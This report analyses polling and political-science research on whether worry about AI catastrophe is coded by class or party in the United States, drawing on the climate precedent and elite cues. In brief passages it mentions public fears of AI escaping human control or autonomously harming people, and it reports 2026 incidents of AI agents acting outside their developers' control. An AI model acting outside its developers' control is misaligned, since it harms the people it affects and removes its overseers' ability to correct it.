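# How class and political coding of catastrophic AI concern shapes its coalitions

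## What does it mean to say that worry about AI catastrophe is coded by class or party?

Catastrophic AI concern is the worry that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, permanent loss of human control or mass death. Many ordinary people share it. In a late 2025 poll of Americans by political scientists, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said that AI will threaten the future of humanity, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. The worry still has a reputation as a preoccupation of the technology elite, partly because technology money funded much of the early work on it and partly because the heads of AI companies have voiced it.

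Who worries about AI catastrophe is a separate question from who campaigns about it and who the public thinks the campaigners are. Opinion polls measure worry, while donor records and staff lists show who campaigns. The public's image of the campaigners is harder to measure because it requires asking people what sort of person they imagine.

Worry about catastrophe also differs from worry about jobs, bias or privacy, most clearly in the remedies people want. A worker who expects AI to replace her may want retraining or limits on automation, and someone denied a loan by an algorithm may want it audited. Someone who fears extinction wants limits on building the most powerful systems, even ones that would never put anyone out of work.

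These worries tend to occur together, though. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) includes a survey of 1,800 Americans, who rated their agreement with four statements: that AI will probably cause widespread unemployment, that people risk losing control over their lives as AI takes over decisions, that military AI can escalate conflicts by accident, and that unchecked AI could pose existential threats to humanity. The average rating was 5.15 on a scale from 1 to 7. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to several questions move together, was 0.82, a high value given the maximum of 1. Someone who fears for jobs probably has at least some fear for humanity too. General polls are therefore hard to interpret, because a rise in "concern about AI" could come from any of these worries.

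Salience is how much an issue influences people when they vote or act, which is different from their opinion on it. Most people can agree with a survey statement about extinction without considering the issue when they vote. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) cites civil rights, climate and gun rights as causes that campaigners got onto the political agenda by raising their salience.

### An elite image with a mass following

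An issue is coded when the public associates it with a class, party or social type, regardless of who holds the view. Environmentalism is a well-measured example. *Most Americans underestimate minorities' environmental concerns* (2018) describes a survey in which Adam Pearson and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 1,200 Americans how concerned they were about the environment and which ages, classes and races they associated with the word "environmentalist". Respondents pictured someone white, educated and middle-class. Yet 54% of the Latinos in the survey called themselves very or extremely concerned, while only 12% of all respondents guessed that Latinos felt that way, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Who Cares About the Environment?*. Nonwhite respondents also underestimated nonwhite concern.

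So even people outside the elite who share a concern can see it as an elite one. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that worked on the study, concluded in *This stereotype is holding back the environmental movement* (2018) that campaigners had overlooked many potential supporters.

The label itself may put people off. In 1991, 78% of Americans called themselves environmentalists, but by 2021 only 41% did. *How different types of environmentalists are perceived* gives one possible explanation, which is that a stereotype of environmentalists as aggressive, stubborn or eccentric has spread. The parties also moved apart on the environment over those thirty years, so the stereotype can't explain the whole decline.

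### The groups and their vocabularies

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a field guide from the Higher Ground Institute, sorts the people fighting over American AI policy into six factions. Unions and civil liberties groups cut across them.

AI safety groups are organisations and researchers whose main aim is to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Much of their early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good by using evidence and calculation. The groups disagree sharply about Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as safety-minded. Some see it as their best hope, while others see it as hypocritical.

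AI ethics groups work against present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. They compete with the safety groups for regulators' attention. Gage credits the ethics groups with influence but found no election spending by them in 2026.

Unions take different positions on AI. The building trades want the construction jobs that data centres bring, two unions of teachers and professors help fund a campaign against industry-backed candidates, and the unions of actors and screenwriters are fighting for consent and pay when their members' work is used to train AI.

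Civil liberties groups, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, defend privacy and free expression against both companies and the state. Like other campaigners, they want to hold AI companies to account, but they often oppose the proposed remedies. For example, when child-safety campaigners ask for online age checks, these groups see a requirement for people to identify themselves to use the internet.

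The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials on the American right who want fast AI development and little regulation. Its main demand is preemption, a federal rule that would override state AI laws.

Populist conservatives distrust large technology companies and want AI restrained. They and the tech right vote for the same party but are in open conflict over preemption.

AI populists, mostly on the left, treat AI mainly as a question of who holds power and wealth. They campaign against new data centres and want AI industry money to embarrass any candidate who takes it.

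These groups use the same words for different things. In the glossary of an earlier edition of the guide, Gage's *AI Factions*, "safety" means preventing extinction to the AI safety groups, preventing bias and discrimination to the AI ethics groups, and protecting children to the populist conservatives. To the tech right, it suggests regulatory capture, in which established companies ask for rules that will keep out their rivals. "Accountability" means technical evaluations of AI models to the safety groups, and antitrust cases and subpoenas to the AI populists. Two groups can therefore sign the same letter in favour of "AI safety" and then want different laws, or quarrel over the word while wanting much the same law. It's hard to tell from outside which is happening.

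### How an issue acquires a coding

An issue's class or party coding develops without anyone deciding on it, usually starting with the first advocates, who define the problem and whose social type people come to associate with it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of AI bills in American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff argue that credible academics can keep both parties listening, while advocates with a known allegiance, such as civil rights groups and technology executives, can provoke the opposing coalition. In Idaho, a computer science professor played a key part in the debate over a bill on algorithms that score defendants before trial, and the bill passed with support from both parties.

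People also notice who funds each side. Leicht warns in *The Flood*, a commentary on money in AI policy, that funds flowing "too narrowly and visibly" provoke opponents and raise suspicion. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit at the centre of the safety side's election spending in 2026, by Gage's account, while the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to the tech right's network. A voter who learns that AI companies and their investors are the largest donors on both sides has some reason to see the whole dispute as a concern of the rich.

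Opponents can use that image to dismiss safety rules as a trick by which big companies shut out small ones, and so avoid answering the argument about extinction. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 forum post written for the AI safety movement, describes a similar move in the climate dispute. According to the post, the fossil fuel lobby spent decades planting the suspicion that climate policy was one item in a left-wing package, and activists who tied climate to other causes then confirmed it.

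News outlets repeat these associations, though not all repeat the same ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that American outlets of different political leanings reported categories of AI risk at different rates. Right-leaning outlets, for example, warned that the government would use AI to push a leftist agenda and threaten free speech. Some of this coverage presumably reflects what readers already believed, so the press is probably amplifying associations as much as creating them.

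The simplest way class or party coding can affect alliances is through trust in the messenger. Few people can judge for themselves whether a future AI system might escape human control, so they judge the speaker. A union member, for example, may well discount a warning from an executive who sells AI.

Another is the elite cue, a signal from a politician, party or other prominent figure from which followers learn where their side stands. Jacobson and colleagues record that Vice President JD Vance gave one at a Paris summit in 2025, when he said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". A Republican who had never considered the issue could learn from this which way the administration leaned.

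The leader of a group may also agree with a proposal but refuse to stand beside its sponsors because members or donors would object. Leicht reports that heavy spending by industry has already led some candidates to stop commenting on AI. Reluctance to be seen with a sponsor is easy to confuse with real disagreement over policy. A civil liberties group that opposes age checks, for example, would reject an age-check law whoever sponsored it.

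### What political scientists know about elite cues

The standard account of elite cues is John Zaller's model in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), which has three steps: receive, accept and sample. People receive political messages to the extent that they pay attention to politics. They accept the messages that fit their existing loyalties, and they judge the fit mostly by who is speaking. When a pollster calls, they sample from the considerations that come to mind and report the result as an opinion.

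Surprisingly, this model implies that the best-informed citizens follow their party most closely, because they are the most likely to have heard the party line. Opinion on the federal budget deficit fits this pattern. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the deficit an important problem in 2007, under George W. Bush, but by 2011, under Barack Obama, Republicans were more likely to do so. In both years, the gap between the parties was widest among the well informed.

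Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, uses the Vietnam War to argue against the idea that informed people with shared values agree simply because they each reason their way to the same view. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more favourable to the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. Slow private reasoning is unlikely to have moved the two groups in opposite directions, but the flow of messages could have. The official case for war was prominent enough to reach both groups, while the less prominent case against it reached only the most attentive.

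In the same essay, Zaller also retracted much of his wider theory. He had thought that scientifically minded experts raise new issues and parties adopt them, but he now gave activists and interest groups a larger role. On abortion, feminists fought their way into the Democratic Party despite resistance from union leaders and some civil rights leaders, and religious conservatives later did the same in the Republican Party. Ordinary partisans then heard clear cues and partly sorted themselves. The correlation between people's views on abortion and their party rose from 0.07 in 1982 to 0.22 in 1997, and from 0.04 to 0.36 among the best informed.

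But people can sort without changing their minds. Abortion views were almost as stable over those fifteen years as party loyalty, and some people left their party over the issue. Opinions that do come from cues can also be shallow. Gabriel Lenz, whose work Zaller discusses, found that partisans adopt their leaders' positions but give them little weight when they vote.

### The climate precedent

Climate change is the example that people in AI policy cite most, because it was not a partisan issue at first. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber, 2017) reviews the history. In 1970 the Senate passed amendments to the Clean Air Act without a dissenting vote. In 1990 further amendments passed with 89 votes in the Senate and by 401 to 25 in the House, where Jim Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, was a cosponsor. In 2015 Inhofe, by then a senator, threw a snowball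 on the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming. A Gallup poll a few weeks later found that 89% of Democrats but only 37% of Republicans expected global warming to happen within their lifetimes.

Guber describes the early agreement as wide but shallow. It held while the public was paying attention and the costs looked small. Once public attention faded, politicians returned to their parties' older preferences. During the 1990s, conservatives organised against the Kyoto treaty on greenhouse gases by attacking both its cost and the science behind it. Climate changed from a "hard" issue, which seemed to demand expertise, to an "easy" one, which people could judge from party identity alone. Political scientists use the term partisan sorting for the general process by which views on an issue come to line up with party.

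Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, found that cues from Democratic leaders mattered more to Republicans' scepticism about climate change than cues from Republican leaders. Many Republicans seem to have formed their views in reaction to what Democrats said. They compared a measure of climate scepticism, built from nearly 200 polls taken between 1986 and 2014, with the party messages in news coverage. Scepticism, including among Republicans, followed messages from Democratic leaders especially. Because a correlation over time can't establish cause, Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, which supported the same reading.

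Cues from politicians don't drive every dispute about science. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two topics on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news more closely doubted climate change more, but following the news had no influence on their views of evolution. Doubts about evolution evidently have sources other than politicians.

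### What this predicts for AI

The prospect of AI catastrophe looks more like climate change than like evolution or abortion. It is technical and remote, people cannot sense it directly as they could smell smog in 1970, and most voters have no settled loyalty that determines their view of it. Party leaders could therefore probably divide the public over it fairly quickly if they took clear and opposite positions.

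Party leaders mostly haven't taken clear sides on AI yet. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, saw a political divide over AI but few leaders taking a strong stand. The Republican coalition sends conflicting cues because it contains both the tech right and populist conservatives. Public opinion is not strongly polarised so far either. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to explain why, and Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports nearly identical levels of concern in the two American parties. Gaps have opened on related questions, including the reputation of AI companies (The Washington Times, 2026) and the technology's economic effects (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial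 intelligence*).

If sorting happens, it should appear first among people who follow politics closely. A survey table that breaks answers down only by party could fail to show it for some time, while one that also splits each party by political attention would show it early. The climate research also implies that a prominent champion can do harm. A Democratic leader who made AI extinction a signature issue might push Republicans away faster than one who stayed silent, whatever Republican leaders said.

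Lawmakers may divide before voters do. Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers that can turn a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue falls into. Early AI bills avoided these triggers, often by requiring only transparency. In Idaho, the cash bail industry supported regulating pretrial algorithms, which threatened its business. The researchers expect agreement to shrink as lobbying becomes better organised and proposals get tougher. Their evidence is limited, since only 129 of the 7,355 legislators they contacted answered the survey, and they studied only bills that passed, which dealt with subjects such as facial recognition and pretrial scoring. Limits on the most powerful AI systems are much tougher than a transparency rule, so by their reasoning measures against catastrophe should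 divide the parties sooner.

The climate precedent may not apply as well outside the United States, because conservative parties elsewhere have generally not followed the Republicans on climate. Guber cites research that treats the American party as an anomaly. The precedent also leaves class largely unexplained. Zaller's model and the climate studies deal with party. The best evidence on class images is the survey about environmentalists, which measured a stereotype but not how much it hurt the movement. A class coding could still become a party coding. The AI populists want Democrats to be the party that stands up to AI money, and if they succeed, the safety groups' largest donor will be an AI company.

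## Do richer or more educated people worry more about AI catastrophe?

Richer or more educated people probably don't worry much more about AI catastrophe. Poorer and less educated Americans are more likely to expect AI to do harm in general, although that gap narrowed between 2025 and 2026. Richer Americans are slightly more likely to think AI could end humanity, but that difference may be due to chance.

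### Harm in daily life

The widest income gap comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a telephone poll of 1,562 American adults that April. Interviewers asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In households earning under $50,000 a year, 59% expected more harm, compared with 30% in households earning over $200,000. Among employed people, 54% of blue-collar workers and 36% of white-collar workers expected more harm, as did 51% of those in union households and 41% of the rest. Among people without a four-year degree, 48% expected more harm, compared with 36% of graduates.

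The gap depends on which harm the interviewer mentions. When Quinnipiac University asked about AI's effect on education, 57% of the lowest income group expected more harm than good, as did 55% of households earning $100,000 to $200,000. Graduates and non-graduates were about equally likely to think AI would reduce the number of jobs (57% and 56%). Poorer people's greater pessimism about AI in daily life may partly reflect how often they use it. In the top income group, 35% used AI tools very often, compared with 10% in the bottom group, and frequent users rarely expected AI to harm them. The causation could also run the other way, since people who expect harm have a reason to avoid AI.

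Much of this gap had closed within a year, leaving the main divide between the very well-off and everyone else. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which repeated the poll in March, found that 60% of the lowest income group expected more harm in daily life, compared with 55% of both middle groups and 41% of the highest. The share had hardly changed among the poorest households, but it had risen by 18 points among those earning $100,000 to $200,000 and from 36% to 50% among white-collar workers.

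In the same 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University also asked people how concerned they were about AI. 39% of graduates and 38% of non-graduates were very concerned, while 86% of graduates and 77% of non-graduates were at least somewhat concerned. These answers are compatible with the ones about harm, because a graduate can be concerned about AI and still expect to gain from it.

Other polls find the well-off more comfortable with AI. Rasmussen Reports and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, surveyed 1,067 likely voters for *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Among those earning under $50,000, 35% were very concerned about AI, compared with 24% of those earning $100,000 to $200,000. Concern barely differed by education. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more had a favourable view of AI, compared with 43% of all voters. The pattern is older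 than ChatGPT. *General attitudes toward AI*, part of a 2019 report by the AI policy research group GovAI, found that 57% of people with four-year degrees supported developing AI, compared with 29% of people with a high school education or less.

### The same comparison for extinction

Few pollsters publish answers about extinction broken down by income, but YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does. In August 2025 YouGov showed 1,128 adult citizens a list of possible causes of human extinction and asked them to pick up to three as the most likely. Overall, 16% picked "robots / artificial intelligence" and 55% picked nuclear war. YouGov also asked whether AI's drawbacks for society outweigh its benefits. The table below shows both sets of answers beside the April 2025 answers about daily life.

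| Household income | More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | Drawbacks for society outweigh benefits (YouGov) | AI a likely cause of extinction (YouGov) | "Don't know" on extinction (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 59% | 33% | 15% | 14% |
| $50,000–100,000 | 46% | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Over $100,000 | 37% up to $200,000, 30% above | 40% | 21% | 6% |

The share of people who expect harm in daily life falls by 29 points from the bottom of the income scale to the top, while the share who choose AI as a cause of extinction rises by six. These numbers are too weak to show that poor people worry about their livelihoods while rich people worry about extinction.

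YouGov's income groups were small, with 450 respondents in the lowest and 242 in the highest. Allowing for weighting, the margin of error on the difference between them is about eight points either way, so the true difference could be zero or slightly negative. The 29-point gap is much more reliable, because its margin would be roughly 13 points even if only 100 people in that poll earned over $200,000.

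The "don't know" answers also explain some of the six points. Poorer respondents were more than twice as likely to pick nothing from the list, which lowers the share of them choosing AI. Among those who gave an answer, 17%, 17% and 22% chose AI. Better-off respondents also chose more items in general, including nuclear war and climate change, which may explain some of their extra votes for AI.

The same poll's general question about AI is also a reason for caution. The richest group was again the most negative, with 40% seeing more drawbacks than benefits. But it was also the most positive, because only 10% of it had no opinion, compared with 22% of the poorest group. Among people with an opinion, the negative share barely varied with income, at 42%, 39% and 44% from poorest to richest. So within this poll, worry about extinction and worry about AI in general have similar income patterns.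 The contrast in the table may come as much from differences between the two pollsters as from differences between the two worries.

People who have worked in the technology industry are about as likely as Americans overall to worry that technology will end the human race. In early 2026 YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens whether they were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Among those who had ever worked in the industry, 43% were concerned, compared with 41% of all Americans. Fewer of the tech workers were undecided, and excluding undecided respondents reverses the order, to about 46% of tech workers and 48% of all Americans. The survey's terms are broad, since "a technology" could mean a nuclear bomb and "ever worked in tech" covers former help-desk workers as well as chief executives. The result is still evidence against the idea that this fear is particular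 to the industry, whatever the make-up of AI safety groups.

### Testing many traits at once

A crosstab shows one trait at a time, but income, education, age and gender overlap. A regression estimates the link between each trait and the answer while holding the others constant. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a regression from a study by Clearer Thinking, a decision-making research organisation. In October 2025 it recruited 403 Americans online and showed them 16 possible concerns about AI in random order. Half saw a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. Participants rated each concern from 0 to 4, and their overall score was the average of the 16 ratings. The median score was 2.63, between "somewhat" and "moderately" concerned.

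The regression had twelve predictors, and household income, education, self-described class and three measures of political outlook did not predict overall concern. Only being a woman and being spiritual did, both weakly. The model explained 8% of the variation in people's scores, and some of that is probably noise, since twelve irrelevant predictors would explain about 3% by chance in a sample of this size.

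With 403 people, the margin of error on a simple correlation is about 0.1 either way. The study can rule out a strong link between class and overall concern, such as a correlation of 0.3, but it could easily miss one of 0.1. A correlation of 0.1 would mean a gap of about 11 percentage points between the richest and poorest fifths in the share of people with above-average concern, which most journalists would report as a class divide. Income, education and class also overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate in a regression, so a modest effect of any one of them is harder to detect.

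The 8% figure also doesn't rule out a large class effect. By a rough calculation, even the 29-point income gap of April 2025 would account for only about 7% of the variance between individuals, because people within each income group differ widely. The better evidence against a large class effect is that income, education and class each did not predict concern.

It is unclear how much this tells us about catastrophe, because only three of the 16 items come close to it: superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work), handing AI more and more control, and weaponised drones. Most of the others concern more familiar harms such as scams, deepfakes and job losses. Here too, people who worry about one item tend to worry about others, and Travis M. reports an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs. But averaging the items could still hide a class difference confined to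 superintelligence.

### Wanting regulation is different from being afraid

In a much larger study, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation". The coefficients for income and education were both positive, but agreement with that statement doesn't directly measure worry about catastrophe.

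Lundgren and Tallberg asked separately whether AI presents an opportunity or a risk to society, and used the answer as one of the predictors of support for regulation. Their income coefficient therefore compares richer and poorer people who see the same level of risk. Among them, the richer ones are keener on regulation, which might be, for instance, because they have more faith that rules work. The coefficient can't show whether richer people see more risk in the first place.

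A second part of the study points the other way. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical rules for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, some meant to protect people and others to promote innovation. Respondents favoured protection on average, but Lundgren and Tallberg found that elites, defined as people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, did so less strongly. Elites also preferred government to company authority more strongly than others did. The comparison was exploratory, and none of the rules dealt with extinction. Still, the results suggest that elites want governments to regulate AI and are somewhat more willing than other people to trade safety for innovation.

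### Class compared with gender, race and religion

The next table gives the gaps in percentage points. A positive number means that the lowest income group worries more than the highest, people without a degree more than people with one, women more than men, or Black respondents more than white respondents.

| Question | Income | Education | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in daily life, April 2025 (Quinnipiac University) | 29 | 12 | 14 | – |
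| More harm than good in daily life, March 2026 (Quinnipiac University) | 19 | 7 | 12 | – |
| Very concerned about AI, March 2026 (Quinnipiac University) | 9 | −1 | 12 | – |
| Very concerned about AI, spring 2025 (Rasmussen Reports) | 20 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| AI a likely cause of extinction, August 2025 (YouGov) | −6 | – | 1 | 1 |

The largest gaps are between income groups, but they are also the least stable. The 20-point gap in the Rasmussen Reports row depends on a top income group of just 31 people. (The education figure in that row compares people who stopped at a high school diploma with those who have a college degree.) Gender gaps on general questions are smaller but more dependable. Women were more worried in every case, and gender was one of the two traits that mattered in the Clearer Thinking study. On extinction, however, men and women were nearly equal, at 16% and 17%.

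The evidence on race is thin. In the YouGov poll, 16% of white, 17% of Black and 20% of Hispanic respondents chose AI as a likely cause of extinction. But 21% of Black respondents answered "don't know", compared with 7% of white respondents. Excluding those answers raises the Black share to about 22% and the white share to 17%. With only 145 Black respondents, that gap could be due to chance.

Religious differences are modest and inconsistent. Rasmussen Reports found 34% of evangelicals and 28% of atheists very concerned about AI, and the Clearer Thinking study also found slightly higher concern among spiritual people. In the Fox News poll, however, Catholics were more favourable to AI than voters as a whole.

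GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*, from the same 2019 report, compares these traits more fairly by putting them in a single regression on support for developing AI. Being a man, having a degree, earning over $100,000 and having no religion each raised support by about a sixth of a standard deviation, or roughly six or seven percentage points. Programming experience had nearly twice the effect of any of these four, while race made no detectable difference. Separating the overlapping traits therefore shrinks the class differences to about the size of the gender difference. The party gap may now be larger than any of these. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in September 2026.

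### How a survey can create or hide a class difference

The level of worry depends a lot on how the question is worded. When people were asked to choose from a list that included nuclear war, 16% picked AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters called human extinction because of AI likely. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". It is much easier to agree that something could potentially happen than to call it likely. If education makes people readier to accept remote possibilities but more reluctant to call them likely, graduates would look more worried on Quinnipiac's question and less worried on Jain's.

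Combining different harms into one measure can also hide differences between groups. *Patterns in the poll data*, Imagining the Digital Future's analysis of an Elon University poll published in 2024, reports that 36% of college graduates expected AI to worsen wealth inequality, compared with 26% of people with a high school education or less. But graduates were also much more likely to expect a positive effect on daily work (46% compared with 21%). An average of the two questions could show no difference by education.

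"Don't know" answers can create a difference or hide one. On the April 2025 question about daily life, leaving them out widens the income gap from 29 points to 36.

How pollsters find respondents might also help explain why the income gap is so wide in Quinnipiac University's poll and absent from YouGov's general question. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, while YouGov draws on an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys online. YouGov weights its sample by education, race and several other traits, but not by income. Poor people who join an online panel are probably more at ease with technology than those who don't, so an opt-in poll may miss some of the low-income people who are most wary of AI.

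The international study has a similar difficulty with education. Only 3% of the British respondents whom Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, about 60 people, were in the lowest education category, and some respondents there counted for more than 16 people each after weighting. About 39% of the whole sample also failed an attention check that told them to ignore the question and tick two particular boxes. Careless answers blur differences between groups, and if carelessness is more common at one level of education, it can produce a difference that has nothing to do with AI.

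## Is worry about AI catastrophe becoming partisan in the United States?

Worry about AI catastrophe is becoming partisan among American voters, mainly because liberals have grown more worried. Conservatives are about as worried that AI could end humanity as they were in 2023. Most people in both parties still want safeguards, but they disagree about what to give up for them, and especially about whether to give up a lead over China.

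### Liberals moved and conservatives didn't

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* breaks the trend down by ideology. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, and by September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Conservatives had been 3 points ahead, and now liberals were 17 points ahead. Liberals account for 19 points of that 20-point swing. (Both of the 2023 figures are below 46%, so either moderates were more worried than both camps or YouGov took the breakdown from another survey that year.)

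Sampling error probably doesn't explain the rise among liberals. Even if each survey reached only 300 of them, the margin of error on the change would be about eight points. With the same margin for conservatives, their worry could have risen or fallen by several points without YouGov detecting it.

Some people may also have changed their political label rather than their view of AI, as some partisans did over abortion. If many worried conservatives had started calling themselves liberals, the worried share of the remaining conservatives should have dropped, but it hardly did. Worried moderates who now call themselves liberals could still account for part of the rise among liberals.

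Republicans used to be more concerned than Democrats about AI in general. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share of Democrats who were more concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Among Republicans, it fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%, which implies about 59% in 2023. A gap of roughly 13 points therefore closed in two years. The national share barely changed because the two shifts nearly cancelled out. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the share of all adults who were more concerned at 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

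Republicans became less concerned about AI in daily life, while conservatives' worry about extinction stayed level. This is some evidence that people treat the two as separate questions, even though people who worry about one usually worry about the other.

Democrats and Republicans had begun to differ over extinction by the end of 2025, when the poll reported by the Cobb County Courier showed a seven-point gap. In early 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. YouGov's September 2026 poll with the Economist found a 24-point gap between the parties on whether AI's risks are very serious, with independents in between at 45%.

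| Date | Question | Pollster | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 46% | about 59% | −13 |
| 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | YouGov | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 51% | 50% | 1 |
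| Early 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | YouGov | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The rows on AI ending humanity compare liberals with conservatives, and the other rows compare the parties. The 24-point gap in the last row may overstate the division over catastrophe because it includes only people who chose a strong answer, and respondents could have taken "risks" to mean job losses or surveillance.

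The October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking found no link between political outlook and overall concern about AI, but it was too small to rule out a gap the size of the one pollsters were then finding on extinction. Its conservative participants did worry slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

### Both parties want safeguards

Republicans are less worried than Democrats but want safety nearly as much. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, 80% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 73% of Republicans chose safety when asked whether safety or innovation mattered most to them in AI. Only 18% of Republicans chose innovation.

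Later that month, Quinnipiac University found that 91% of adults thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. That must include most Republicans. If Republicans are about 30% of adults, and the other 9% were all Republicans, 70% of Republicans would still have called guardrails important. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

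Majorities of both parties also say AI is developing too fast, as do 64% of Americans overall, according to an October 2026 AP-NORC poll covered in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Most don't favor a halt. In a Quinnipiac University poll that offered several options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference for slowing AI over stopping it, in a poll where most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

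Support for regulation also predates the summer of 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026). Majorities across party lines said government had not done enough to regulate AI, according to The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*.

*AI message testing August 2026* (Engagious, 2026) found that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, tighter export controls on AI chips and more say for citizens over data centres. People with no fear of extinction might like export controls because they distrust China, or local control of data centres because they worry about their electricity bills. Engagious had less success in making people worry. Warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals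 but not to conservatives.

"Guardrails" is also a vague word, and respondents who endorse it commit to very little. Disagreement could still appear once a pollster names the agency that would enforce them. In March 2025, Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The pattern was reversed for the European Union, which 54% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans trusted. A Democrat and a Republican might both want strict rules but disagree about whether the current federal government should write them.

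### China and the price of slowing down

Voters divide more clearly when a pollster asks whether they would accept slower AI development for the sake of safety. In a Politico poll from September 2026, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that respondents were split on whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the danger. Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritize a lead over China and other countries.

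By contrast, 86% accepted slower development in a Quinnipiac University poll question that mentioned no rival. Most people will evidently accept a delay, but many object to losing a race, and they may not see a delay that way until someone points it out. Opponents of regulation therefore have a strong incentive to bring up China, and supporters have an incentive to talk only about standards.

Two voters can agree about the danger of AI and still disagree about whether to slow its development. Suppose both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. One thinks an American slowdown would halve that chance by giving researchers more time to make AI safe, and so has good reason to want one. The other expects Chinese companies to build the same systems anyway, and so thinks a slowdown might cut the chance only to 9% and would give China the lead. A poll on whether AI could destroy humanity would not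 show this disagreement.

They might also be imagining different catastrophes. Quinnipiac University found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so autonomously. Building AI faster than a hostile government looks like a defence if the main danger is that government using AI, but building faster looks reckless in any country if the main danger is an AI system that escapes human control.

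In Pew Research Center's March 2025 survey, 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats distrusted China to regulate AI, so distrust of China alone can't explain the difference between the parties. They probably differ more in how much they value American dominance. If so, a proposal for a verifiable slowdown by both the United States and China should divide voters less than a proposal for the United States to slow down alone.

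### Which events fit the timing?

Three developments could have made liberals more worried. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and favoured light regulation of AI. Democrats and the democratic socialist senator Bernie Sanders began to talk about the danger. A series of incidents and warnings about AI agents acting outside their developers' control followed in the summer of 2026.

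The change in whom people trust on AI fits with Trump's return to office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares 2024, when Joe Biden was president, with February 2026. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. This could simply be the usual distrust of a government run by the other party. The answers about AI companies are more informative, because no election changed who ran them. The share with little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans.

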